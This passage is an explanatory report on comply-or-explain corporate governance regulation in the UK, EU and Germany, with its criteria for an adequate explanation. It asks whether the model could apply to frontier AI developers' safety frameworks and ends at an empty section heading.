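# Comply-or-explain regulation as a model for frontier AI safety frameworks

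## What comply-or-explain regulation is and where AI safety frameworks come in

Comply-or-explain regulation lets a firm depart from a published code of good practice if it discloses the departure and explains why. It began in British corporate governance (how boards direct and control companies), and the UK Corporate Governance Code still works this way.

Rolls-Royce explained a departure from the UK Corporate Governance Code in its 2019 annual report. Irene Dorner became chair of the company's remuneration committee, which deals with executive pay, on 1 January 2020, after the previous chair left at the end of 2019. Under Provision 32 of the Code, a new chair should already have served on a remuneration committee for at least 12 months, but Dorner had served for five. Rolls-Royce acknowledged the requirement and argued that she was ready because she had attended six of the committee's meetings,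 sat on the audit committee for four years, and spent two years as a human resources manager for a workforce of 55,000 at HSBC. *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) presents the passage as an example of a good explanation. The report was published by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK body that writes the Code and reviews how companies report against it.

That departure would end on its own within months. Others have no end date, such as keeping a chair in post for more than nine years. The Financial Reporting Council wants more detail in such a case, including the board's criteria for keeping the chair.

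### The three parts of the model

The first part is the code. The UK Code contains principles, which are general aims that every company must apply in its own way, and provisions, which are specific practices that a company may either follow or explain not following. For example, one principle is that a board should consider its members' length of service and refresh its membership regularly. The nine-year limit for chairs is a provision that gives readers a specific way to check this.

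The second part is a duty to disclose each departure and explain it. Philip Shrives and Niamh Brennan, professors of accounting and management, argue in Board Agenda that a company can report non-compliance without explaining it, since an explanation has to give coherent causes and reasons. The explanation should also cover what the firm does instead, because replacing a safeguard is different from simply dropping it.

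The third part is the readers who judge the explanation. In the UK these are mainly shareholders, who elect the directors and can vote them out. The Financial Reporting Council urges shareholders and their proxy advisers (firms that advise investors how to vote) to judge a company's alternative arrangement on its merits and not to favour strict compliance for its own sake. The model depends heavily on these readers, because if nobody reads the explanations, or readers can't act on a bad one, a company only has to write a paragraph to depart from the code.

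### Where the model came from

The FRC, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury in May 1991 because they feared that investors had lost confidence in company accounts and auditors. Scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's business empire increased this concern while the committee was at work. Its report (Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance, 1992) contained a short Code of Best Practice for all listed companies registered in the UK. The committee wanted, among other things, a clear division of responsibilities at the head of a company, at least three non-executive directors on every board, and an audit committee.

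The Cadbury Report recommended that companies state in their annual reports whether they complied, name each point on which they did not, and say why. The London Stock Exchange intended to make this statement a condition of listing, which it could enforce like its other conditions, if necessary by publishing a formal censure. Auditors were to review the parts of the statement that they could verify objectively. According to Shrives and Brennan in Board Agenda, William Kay, a journalist at the *Financial Times*, coined the name "comply or explain" shortly afterwards.

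The Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance wanted to avoid a single rule for firms of every size and kind. It asked companies to follow the Code in the light of their own circumstances, and smaller ones that could not yet comply with parts of it could give their reasons instead. The committee also wanted to avoid what people now call box-ticking. It argued that statutory measures would impose a minimum standard, and that boards would be more likely to comply with the letter of it than with the spirit.

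The committee also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies failed to back the Code, which gave the first firms to report against it a reason besides shareholder pressure to take it seriously. Some contemporaries still doubted that voluntary provisions would achieve much. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Initial criticism*, Cadbury replied that shareholders, as the owners, had to exert the pressure.

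In an essay for the Financial Reporting Council's *Comply or Explain* (2012), the economist Marco Becht found that every European Union member state and more than 60 other countries had copied or adapted the Cadbury Code, with the United States as the notable exception. But in its 2026 guidance, the Council complained that some stakeholders had turned the Code into a compliance exercise, and that companies felt unable to depart from it.

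### How it differs from other kinds of regulation

Under a binding rule, a firm cannot choose to explain instead of complying. If it breaks the rule, it has broken the law, and good reasons can at most reduce the penalty. By contrast, a firm can ignore a purely voluntary code without saying anything. Cadbury's Code would have been purely voluntary without the stock exchange's listing condition, which left compliance optional but required firms to explain any non-compliance.

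Under a general disclosure duty, a firm describes what it does, but readers have no provision to compare the description with. Becht proposed in his 2012 essay that Europe move in this direction, under the slogan "do not comply but just explain". He objected that the existing codes embarrassed companies into conforming even where a different arrangement might have suited them. The Dutch code of 2003 and the South African code of 2009 had tried to reduce this embarrassment by replacing "comply" with "apply", a milder change whose effectiveness Becht thought debatable. The drawback of his own proposal is that, without named provisions as a benchmark, readers must work out for themselves which of a firm's practices are unusual.

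A waiver is a regulator's permission to disregard a rule, which a firm must get before it acts. Under comply-or-explain, the board decides without needing permission, and readers judge the decision afterwards. Licensing gives officials even more control than waivers do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in December that the MONITOR Act, a bill from US senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced AI model.

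Finally, some codes give firms a presumption of compliance with a binding law, meaning that the authorities will ordinarily treat a firm that follows the code as meeting the law. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is close to this type, because a provider that does not adhere to it must demonstrate to the European Commission that it complies with the EU AI Act by "alternative adequate means". Such a provider is still bound by the law, and it must explain itself to an authority instead of to the market.

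### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, several frontier developers have published safety frameworks describing how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

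Most frontier AI safety frameworks share an if-then structure. The developer defines a level of dangerous capability, commits to testing whether a model has reached it, and names the safeguards required if it has. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help a person with only basic training create a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. For a higher threshold, "Critical", the framework also requires safeguards during development.

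METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers and finds nine recurring elements. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and it introduced the concept of such policies in 2023.

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous capability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
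| Model weight security | Protection of the trained model against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures against misuse of the model once people can use it | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When it will hold back a model for lack of safeguards | 9 |
| Halting development | When it will stop building a model for lack of safeguards | 8 |
| Capability elicitation | How tests will draw out everything the model can do | 7 |
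| Evaluation frequency | When and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Who oversees the framework, inside or outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How it will revise the framework | 12 |

These counts describe the texts as of December 2025, and they are a poor guide to how strong each element is. The promises to halt have been especially weak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

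The twelve developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the other eight signatories as having no framework, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now Z.ai. The other two are IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two leading Chinese developers that had not signed the pledge, also had no framework when the Future of Life Institute gathered its evidence.

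A broader definition would raise the total. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published version 2.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2026. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites it, but it is not among the twelve.

Developers wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most AI risk management as voluntary. However, laws in the EU and California have begun to cover these frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

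### Could a duty to explain work for AI developers?

Suppose a developer promises to finish its biological weapons tests before releasing a model, then releases the model first. It may have had a good reason, or wanted to beat a competitor. At present, outsiders may never find out. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies adhere to their frameworks, and recommends that outside bodies check. Another response is comply-or-explain regulation, which would require the developer to disclose the departure and defend it in public. The question is whether such a duty could restrain developers from departing from safety standards, given how it has worked for companies. No regulator or scholar appears to have set out a complete scheme of this kind for AI under that name, so the case for it rests largely on analogy.

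The analogy is attractive because nobody yet knows which safety practices will suit future models, and a rigid rule could lock in a bad test or forbid a better one. Cadbury's committee would have recognised this reasoning. But each of the three parts of comply-or-explain looks different when the firm is an AI developer.

There is no single code for frontier AI safety. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes fragmented thresholds that companies have set ad hoc and with little justification. A developer could therefore depart from a standard that others wrote, such as the EU Code of Practice, or from its own framework, and the second case has no close parallel in the UK Code. Rolls-Royce could not amend Provision 32 when its committee chair resigned, but an AI developer can revise a commitment it finds inconvenient. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's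 framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Revisions may well reflect honest learning, but if developers had to explain only departures, they could easily avoid explaining by revising the framework instead.

The duty to disclose also depends on someone being able to tell when a departure has occurred. Anyone can check whether a person has served twelve months on a committee, but many framework commitments are much looser. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the same twelve developers, found these commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. A developer with commitments this vague will seldom have a departure to report. A company that adopted every leading practice then in use among its peers would have scored only 54%, which was three times the median.

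The greatest difference may be in who reads the explanations. A shareholder who accepts a poor explanation for a weak board risks his own money and can object by voting. Severe harm from an AI model would fall mostly on people who hold no shares in the developer, and shareholders might even profit from a hasty release. Legal culture also differs, as nine of the twelve developers belong to American companies, and the United States is the one country Becht singled out for not having adopted comply-or-explain.

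## How UK and EU law make companies follow a code or explain

As under Cadbury's scheme, listing rules require companies to report against the UK Corporate Governance Code. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial markets regulator, now writes these rules, and a company accepts them when it lists its shares in London.

According to the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), the duty covers companies in the FCA's listing categories for commercial companies and closed-ended investment funds, including foreign ones. It does not cover private companies, although 2018 regulations require the largest to disclose their governance arrangements. Owners can therefore avoid the Code by keeping their company off the stock market. A similar duty for AI developers would need to depend on something other than a listing, because the danger from a model does not depend on whether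 its developer is listed.

### What the listing rules require

The FCA's *UKLR 6 Equity shares (commercial companies)*, the listing rules chapter for the main category of companies, requires two statements about the Code in each annual report. In one, the company must describe how it has applied the principles, in a way that lets shareholders evaluate what it did. The rule does not let the company set a principle aside and explain why. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) calls this approach "apply and explain".

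In the other statement, the company must say whether it complied with all the relevant provisions throughout the accounting period. If it did not, it must name the provisions it departed from and give its reasons. Where a provision sets a continuing requirement, the company must also give the period in which it did not comply. For example, a company with too few independent directors on its board from March to July would have to report those months.

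The listing rule does not require the company to describe what it does instead, or to say when it will comply with the provision again. The FRC expects a good explanation to include both, but a company that gives only a sentence of reasons still meets the rule.

The FCA also uses this technique without the FRC, by writing its own targets into its listing rules. The rules set three targets for boards: women should hold at least 40% of the seats, a woman should hold at least one of four senior positions, and at least one director should come from a minority ethnic background. A company that misses a target must say which one and why.

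Elsewhere in the chapter, a company that explains a breach is still in breach. A company with a controlling shareholder must be able to run its main business independently of that shareholder. If it no longer can, it must notify the FCA without delay and give the background and reasons in its annual report. Under the FCA's guidance, the regulator may still act on the underlying breach. The explanation only informs readers, but in an annual report it can look almost identical to an explanation of a departure from the Code.

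### Missing, false and weak explanations

A company that leaves out the statement entirely breaks a listing rule. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can fine or publicly censure the company and penalise any director who was knowingly involved. The FRC has no comparable power over reporting against the Code. It reads the annual reports of about 100 randomly chosen companies a year and publishes its findings, so it doesn't review most listed companies in any given year.

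A false statement is harder to catch than a missing one. HSF Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021) recounts that the FRC found an unexpectedly high number of companies claiming full compliance that their own reports could not demonstrate. The FCA can impose the same penalties for a false statement as for a missing one. Investors who lost money by relying on a false statement in a company's annual report can also sue the company, but they have to show that a director knew the statement was untrue or was reckless about whether it was. Few investors could trace a loss to an undisclosed departure from, for example, the rule on who chairs a committee.

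Before the report comes out, auditors must review what the company says about Provision 6, which covers ways for the workforce to raise concerns, and Provisions 24 to 29, which cover the audit committee, risk and internal controls. The listing rules don't require them to review a claim that the chair is independent or that directors' pay follows the Code.

Regulators mostly do not intervene when a company's explanation is true but weak. The listing rule requires "the company's reasons" and sets no standard for them. The FRC's *Overview of the Corporate Governance Code 2024* says that the listing rules require the reporting, while the content is for shareholders to consider. Shareholders can question the board, vote against directors or sell their shares. People have long disagreed about whether a regulator should do some of this judging.

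Shareholders' power to vote directors out depends partly on the Code itself. One of its provisions is that every director should stand for re-election each year, so a company could in principle depart from it and explain why. Shareholders could still remove a director by a simple majority at any time under the Companies Act 2006, but they would have to organise the vote themselves, and removing a director would not undo the company's departure from the Code.

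### The 2024 Code and the declaration on internal controls

After three official reviews of auditing and its regulation, the government invited the FRC in 2022 to strengthen the Code in specific areas. The FRC consulted on a long list of changes, but CMS's *Revised UK Corporate Governance Code and Guidance* reports that the FRC dropped more than half of them in November 2023, citing feedback from stakeholders and the government's wish to reduce red tape. The FRC published the current Code on 22 January 2024, and most of it applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2025.

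Under a new Principle C, boards should report on the outcomes of their decisions and clearly explain any departure from a provision. The FRC says reporting on outcomes is meant to move companies away from boilerplate, meaning standard wording that would fit any firm. Because companies must apply every principle, the clarity of an explanation is no longer only a matter of guidance, and a regulator could argue that a company with an unclear explanation had failed to apply Principle C. That argument is limited because the listing rule only requires the company to state how it applied the principle, and the FRC still leaves investors to decide whether an explanation is satisfactory.

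The FRC also made narrower changes. It moved several provisions on audit committees into a separate standard and added detail on terms that let a company withhold or recover directors' pay.

The most demanding change is to Provision 29, on internal controls, which are the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, its operations safe and its conduct legal. Under the 2018 Code, a board had to monitor its controls, review their effectiveness at least once a year and report on the review, which it could do by describing its process. In the FRC's 2023 sample, only 27 of 100 companies reported on all their material controls.

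For financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, the board should also declare whether the company's material controls were effective on the balance sheet date. It should describe any that were not, and what it has done or plans to do about them. The first declarations will appear in annual reports published in 2027.

A declaration like this can turn out to be wrong, which is hardly possible for a description of a process. If a board declares its cybersecurity controls effective in December and a long-standing flaw in them is discovered in February, shareholders can point to the specific statement that was wrong. AI developers face the same choice with their safety frameworks, because they can report either that they reviewed their safeguards or that the safeguards worked.

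The board decides which controls are material and need not obtain outside assurance for its declaration. The FRC contrasts this with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on company accounts. Under that Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer are responsible for the controls, an accounting firm must attest to management's assessment, and the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces the requirement. But the US duty covers only controls over financial reporting, while Provision 29 also covers operational and compliance controls. Provision 29 is also comply-or-explain, so a board may decline to make the declaration if it explains why.

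### The EU's corporate governance statement

The European Commission decided against a single corporate governance code for the whole EU in 2003. It preferred to leave the codes to each country and harmonise the duty to report against them. Directive 2006/46/EC did this by adding Article 46a to the Fourth Company Law Directive, the EU's existing law on company accounts. The Accounting Directive (2013/34/EU) replaced that law in 2013 and kept the duty in its Article 20.

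Article 20 applies to companies whose securities trade on a regulated market in the EU. Each must include a corporate governance statement in its management report. The statement has to identify the code that the company is subject to or has chosen to apply, and where the company departs from it, the statement must specify which parts and why. The company must also describe the following:

- its internal control and risk management systems for financial reporting
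- how its shareholder meeting works, unless national law already sets this out
- the composition and operation of its boards and their committees

A company can also decline to use a code at all if it explains why. A 2012 version of the British rule, which the PRA (the UK's banking regulator) keeps online, follows Article 46a and covers a company that decides not to "apply" any provisions of a code. The current version follows Article 20 and uses "refer to" instead of "apply".

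The UK kept these requirements when it left the EU. They are now in the FCA's *DTR 7.2 Corporate governance statements*, and a company that makes both of the statements on the UK Code has met the core of them. Deloitte warns companies that this part of the FCA's rules has no "comply or explain" element and that they may face sanctions for breaking it. That applies to the duty to publish the statement, and a company can still depart from the code itself.

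EU law is vague about the consequences of a poor explanation. The directive makes board members collectively responsible for drawing up and publishing the statement. It also requires member states to set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", so the same poor explanation could have quite different consequences in different member states. The auditor must check that the company has explained its departures from the code, but does not have to form an opinion on whether the reasons are good.

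### Germany's declaration of conformity

German law goes further than the directive. Section 161 of the Stock Corporation Act, which dates from 2002, requires the boards of every listed company to make an annual declaration about the German Corporate Governance Code. This duty applies to both the management board, which runs the company, and the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. A commission appointed by the federal government writes the code, and the justice ministry publishes it in the official gazette.

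The boards must declare that the company has followed and is following the code's recommendations, or say which ones it has not followed or is not following. Since 2009 they have also had to explain why. The code also contains milder "suggestions", which a company may ignore without disclosing it.

The words "is following" make the declaration partly a statement about the present and the near future. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has held that the boards must correct the declaration during the year if they depart from it. In the UK, a company that departs from a provision in February can wait until its next annual report to disclose it. The German approach would be much more useful for an AI developer, which might release several models before its next annual report.

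In February 2009 the court also attached consequences to false declarations, in a case that arose from the media entrepreneur Leo Kirch's long dispute with Deutsche Bank. The bank's boards had declared that they followed a recommendation to tell shareholders about conflicts of interest on the supervisory board, but the supervisory board's report omitted a conflict arising from that dispute. The court held that shareholders can challenge the resolution approving board members' conduct over the year, known in Germany as the discharge, if the declaration was wrong on a more than minor point and those members knew or should have known it. A second ruling that September added that the missing information must matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote.

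Losing the discharge embarrasses a board and can involve it in long litigation, but it does not remove anyone from office or make anyone pay damages. Some lower courts had also been willing to overturn elections to the supervisory board, but in October 2018 the Federal Court of Justice held that an incorrect declaration is not grounds for challenging such an election.

The German decisions also concern accuracy, since the judge compares what the boards declared with what they did, as courts routinely do. A company that declares a departure and gives a weak reason runs much less legal risk than one that wrongly claims to comply. German law therefore gives companies a strong incentive to disclose departures and a weaker one to justify them well.

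### From explanations to binding duties, and back

A government can use comply-or-explain to introduce a standard gently, then make it binding once firms are used to it. This has partly happened with the UK Code. Provisions 30 and 31 cover whether a company can continue as a going concern and its longer-term prospects. The listing rules separately require companies incorporated in the UK to make statements containing the information in both provisions, and do not accept an explanation instead.

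The EU used a similar approach for sustainability reporting. Directive 2014/95/EU, the Non-Financial Reporting Directive, required large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees to report on environmental, social, human rights and anti-corruption matters. If a company had no policy on one of these, it could give "a clear and reasoned explanation" for not having one. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 removed that option. It introduced detailed common standards and compulsory outside assurance, and the Commission expected it to cover about 50,000 companies, up from about 11,700 under the earlier directive.

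The EU then reversed part of this. In 2025 it delayed the new duties for most companies that had not yet started reporting, and in February 2026 it adopted much narrower ones. From the 2027 financial year, the directive covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover. The EU did not return the other companies to comply-or-explain, so the directive requires them neither to report nor to give reasons for not reporting. Many of them therefore end up with fewer disclosure duties than they had before the EU tightened the rules.

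In the UK, comply-or-explain has survived an attempt to replace it. Seers (2026) recounts in *UK regulator abandons mandatory climate disclosures for listed companies* that the FCA first made a climate rule in 2020. Companies with a premium listing had to make the disclosures recommended by the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, an international body, or explain why they had not. The FCA later extended the rule to other listed companies.

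The FCA also limited the reasons it would ordinarily accept for not disclosing. Its guidance on the rule in force until the end of 2026 expects companies to make the disclosures unless they face "transitional challenges" in obtaining data or building the necessary models. Even then, it expects them to be able to describe their governance and risk management. This approach falls between a mandate and a free choice, because companies may still explain but know in advance that some reasons will ordinarily be rejected. By the FCA's own count, 92% of FTSE 350 companies complied in their 2025 reports.

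Since April 2022, the Companies Act has required large companies, including listed ones with more than 500 employees, to make climate disclosures. Directors can still omit some items if they reasonably believe readers can understand the business without them, but they must explain why.

In *Aligning listed issuers’ sustainability disclosures with international standards* (January 2026), the FCA proposed to tighten its own rule and replace the Task Force's recommendations with new UK Sustainability Reporting Standards. Of these standards, S2 covers climate and S1 covers sustainability more widely. According to a UK government summary, S2 would become mandatory except for Scope 3 emissions, which arise in a company's supply chain and from the use of its products. Scope 3 and S1 disclosures would stay on comply-or-explain.

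The FCA's own advisory panels for listing specialists and market practitioners called the proposal disproportionate (LAAP and MPP, 2026). They wanted companies to try the standards voluntarily first, after which the FCA could consider comply-or-explain or a mandate if the evidence showed a net benefit. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, instead objected to leaving S1 on comply-or-explain indefinitely.

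The FCA dropped the mandate in its final rules, which it announced in *PS26/19* (2026) on 30 September. The rules put both S1 and S2 on a comply-or-explain basis, so no climate disclosure under the standards becomes mandatory through the listing rules in 2027. They apply to accounting periods starting on or after 1 January 2027, and the first reports will follow in 2028. Companies get an extra year for Scope 3 and two extra years for the wider disclosures. Seers reports that firms had raised concerns about cost and competitiveness, and that the EU and the United States had already retreated from their own climate disclosure plans.

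The FCA's *UK Listing Rules (Sustainability Reporting Standards Disclosure) Instrument 2026* (2026) requires a company that does not fully meet S2 to summarise the requirements it has missed, give its reasons and describe any steps it is taking towards meeting them. The outgoing rule also required the company to say when it expected to meet them. The new rule does not, which makes it easier for a company to keep explaining the same gap year after year. The instrument also introduces a requirement, with no opt-out, for every company to say whether it has obtained outside assurance for its disclosures and, if so, from whom and to what standard.

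These rules differ widely in who writes the standard and in what can happen to a firm that breaks them.

| Rule | Who writes the code or standard | Who must explain | Who judges the reasons | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Corporate Governance Code | FRC | Companies in two FCA listing categories | Shareholders | FCA fine or censure for a missing or false statement; shareholder votes for weak reasons |
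| Article 20 of Directive 2013/34/EU | National bodies | Companies with securities on an EU regulated market | Mainly shareholders; auditors check only that an explanation is there | Varies by member state |
| Section 161 of the German Stock Corporation Act | Government-appointed commission | Both boards of a listed company | Shareholders; courts rule on whether the declaration is accurate | Courts can annul the discharge vote after a seriously incorrect declaration |
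| UK sustainability disclosure from 2027 | UK government, adapting international standards | Listed companies in the categories the FCA specifies | Mainly investors | FCA fine or censure for a missing or false statement |

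## What counts as an adequate explanation

The UK listing rules require a company only to give its reasons for not complying, so a board that let one person serve as both chair and chief executive could write that it considered this right for the company. *What constitutes an explanation under 'comply or explain'* (2012), the FRC's report of discussions between companies and investors, counts that as a reason only "in a technical sense".

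The discussions took place in December 2011, when the European Commission was considering whether regulators should check explanations. The FRC wanted to show that the existing system could improve without new rules. Participants proposed that a company should give the background, a convincing rationale, and its measures against any added risk, and say when it would comply with the provision again. The FRC still uses this list. Participants also agreed that an explanation should be understandable and persuasive.

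### The FRC's five criteria

Under the Financial Reporting Council's March 2026 guidance, a good explanation should do the following:

1. **Set the context.** The company names the provision and describes the circumstances of the departure.
2. **Give a convincing rationale.** It describes what it does instead and why it chose that arrangement.
3. **Consider risks and mitigation.** It states any risks of the arrangement and what it is doing about them. If it sees none, it is good practice to mention risks that could arise later.
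4. **Say whether and when it will comply.** If the departure is indefinite, it says so and explains what might make it reconsider.
5. **Be understandable and persuasive.** It uses plain language and enough detail for investors to evaluate the departure.

Unlike the other items, persuasiveness is a judgment about the whole explanation, and readers can disagree about it. Researchers who grade explanations have mostly had to look for features they can identify more consistently.

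The Financial Reporting Council's (FRC) 2026 guidance describes the criteria as a checklist and lets each company decide how far to address them. The 2021 version was stricter: it expected companies to address all five, told those with indefinite departures from the Code to explain them afresh each year, and warned that shareholder support could not replace a full explanation. The 2026 version contains none of this. The FRC (2026) blamed companies' reluctance to depart from the Code on a culture of suspicion among companies, investors and advisers. Softer guidance may encourage companies to be more open, but it also makes a thin explanation easier to defend.

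Under the FRC's 2024 Code, companies should also report the impact of what they did, which the checklist does not cover. For example, a company that replaced an external board review with an internal one would have to report what difference the internal review made.

### What the European Commission's list adds

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 9 April 2014* (2014) is a non-binding text on how companies should explain departures under EU law. Like the FRC's criteria, it calls for the reasons, any alternative measure and, for a temporary departure, the expected date of compliance. It also calls for a description of how the company decided to depart, which the FRC's criteria omit.

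An explanation of how the board decided to depart from the code can show whether it weighed the departure in advance or discovered it during the drafting of the annual report. It also gives readers facts they may be able to check, such as which committee considered the matter and when. The FRC comes closest to requesting such an account when it asks for the criteria a board used to keep a chair beyond nine years.

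The Commission also says explicitly that the information should be accurate. The FRC does not mention accuracy in its general criteria, although its advice on chairs who were not independent when appointed is that the reasons should be "genuine".

The Commission asks only for enough information to let readers assess the consequences of a departure. It does not ask companies to identify risks or describe mitigation. It also gives no guidance on timing when a departure is indefinite, whereas the FRC wants the company to say so and explain what could change its decision. The two lists would work better together than separately.

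### The Rolls-Royce explanation and three weak ones

The FRC credits Rolls-Royce with meeting all five criteria when it explained Irene Dorner's appointment as chair of the remuneration committee. The explanation is specific. The compliance statement in Rolls-Royce's *Directors' Report* names Provision 32 and gives the page where the explanation appears, and the details of Dorner's experience would fit no other company.

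The FRC is generous about risk, however, because Rolls-Royce doesn't name any. One obvious risk was that a chair with only five months on the committee would struggle to challenge executives over pay, especially with shareholders about to vote on a new pay policy. Dorner and her predecessor, Ruth Cairnie, had consulted shareholders on that policy together, which looks like mitigation, but readers have to infer which risk it was meant to address. They also have to work out when Dorner would have served twelve months from the date she joined the committee, 1 August 2019.

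Rolls-Royce also explained why Dorner could do the job without explaining why it had not chosen someone who met the provision. *Directorate Change* (2019), dated 20 September, announced Cairnie's resignation and Dorner's appointment more than three months before they took effect. The annual report lists two other members of the committee, Lewis Booth and Beverly Goulet, who had each been on the board for over two years. There may have been good reasons to pass over both. Booth, for example, already chaired the audit committee and was approaching nine years on the board. But Rolls-Royce did not say whether it had considered them.

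The weak explanations that the FRC quotes all concern Provision 9, under which a chair should be independent when appointed. One company wrote that it had fully explained and justified the matter at the time of the appointment. Another said it supported its chair to retain the chair's skills and experience and ensure continuity for customers. A third reported that its non-executive directors had determined that the chair still led the board effectively. The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) still lists chair independence among the most common subjects of departure.

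The FRC calls such explanations vague. Its five criteria show where each one fails.

| Criterion | Rolls-Royce | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Met | Partly met: identifies the departure but not its cause | Missed | Missed |
| Rationale | Met, but without comparing candidates | Missed: refers to an earlier explanation | Partly met: gives a generic reason | Missed: gives only a conclusion |
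| Risks and mitigation | Partly met: names no risk | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Whether and when it will comply | Partly met: readers must work out the date | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Understandable and persuasive | Met | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Company A may well have published a good explanation earlier, because under Provision 9, a board should publish its reasons when a chief executive is to become chair. But someone reading the annual report would have to find those reasons elsewhere, and they might be years out of date.

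The FRC would have wanted all three companies to explain why the chair was not independent and why a new, independent chair might not have offered the same or better skills. It also wanted them to describe the risks to the board and any succession plans. This test is tougher than the one it applied to Rolls-Royce, which did not have to compare Dorner with anyone. The difference is reasonable, since Dorner was only seven months short of the required service, while a chair who lacks independence may stay for years.

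### Notifications, excuses and proofs of equivalence

An explanation is easy to confuse with three other kinds of statement. In a notification, a firm reports that it has departed from a provision without saying why. In an excuse, the firm gives a cause that makes it less blameworthy but does not defend what it did next. A proof of equivalence demands more than an explanation because the firm must show that its alternative achieves the provision's aim at least as well.

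Suppose a large company skips the external review of its board, which Provision 21 expects at least every three years. If it reports only that it held no external review, it has given a notification. Adding that the reviewer withdrew at the last minute turns this into an excuse. The company begins to explain when it describes the internal review it held instead, says why it thought that review would be good enough, and gives a date for the next external one. To prove equivalence, it would need evidence that an internal review was as likely as an external one to expose the board's weaknesses.

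Some companies confuse a timeline for compliance with an explanation. The FRC's 2023 review, which FM magazine's *UK FRC* quotes, found unexplained departures where companies had reported only when they would comply. A date is useful, but shareholders can't learn from it why the company departed from the provision or what protects them in the meantime.

The FRC accepts that some departures are unavoidable, for example when a director resigns without notice and leaves the board with too few independent members. The resignation is a sound excuse at first, but it becomes less relevant with each month that the board fails to recruit a replacement.

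### Must the alternative be as good as the provision?

The UK Code has moved away from anything like a test of equivalence. The FRC's 2012 report quotes the Code then in force, which allowed an alternative to a provision if good governance could be achieved "by other means". The company was supposed to show that its practices were consistent with the principle behind the provision. The wording later loosened, as a comparison by the law firm White & Case (2024) shows. In the 2018 Code, an alternative "may be justified in particular circumstances". In the 2024 Code, companies may depart from a provision for reasons such as their size, history or ownership.

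The guidance has loosened too, though less clearly. In 2021 the Financial Reporting Council asked companies to show how their alternative was "more efficient and appropriate" than the Code's approach. The 2026 version drops that request but still says that a meaningful explanation shows the alternative to be more appropriate and beneficial. In it, the Council asks investors to judge whether the arrangement is more suitable and effective for that particular company. The European Commission lets a company explain how its measure achieves the aim of the recommendation or of the code as a whole, or simply how it contributes to good governance.

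In general, a firm's alternative to following a provision need only suit the firm, though a UK company must still apply the relevant principle. Board Agenda's *UK watchdog highlights governance code flexibility* (2026) reports that Richard Moriarty, the FRC's chief executive, cited Marks & Spencer and British American Tobacco as examples of flexibility because both had kept their chairs beyond nine years. Such a company can hardly argue that keeping its chair refreshes the board as well as appointing a new one would, but it can argue that continuity matters more for the time being. It must still show that it considers length of service and regularly refreshes its board.

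The Code comes closer to treating alternatives as equivalent to compliance in its rules on workforce engagement. Provision 5 lists three methods, including a director appointed from the workforce, and a board that uses none of them must explain why it considers its own arrangements effective. Under the 2021 guidance, a company that gave this explanation could report that it had complied.

Accepting an explanation because the departure suits the company would be much harder to justify for AI safety, where outsiders would bear most of the harm. Replacing a thorough test for dangerous capabilities with a quicker one might suit a developer's release schedule but expose the public to more risk. A developer that departs from a provision protecting outsiders should therefore have to show that its alternative offers something closer to equivalent protection. That would be difficult to prove if nobody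 had measured how well the original test worked.

### Four hard cases

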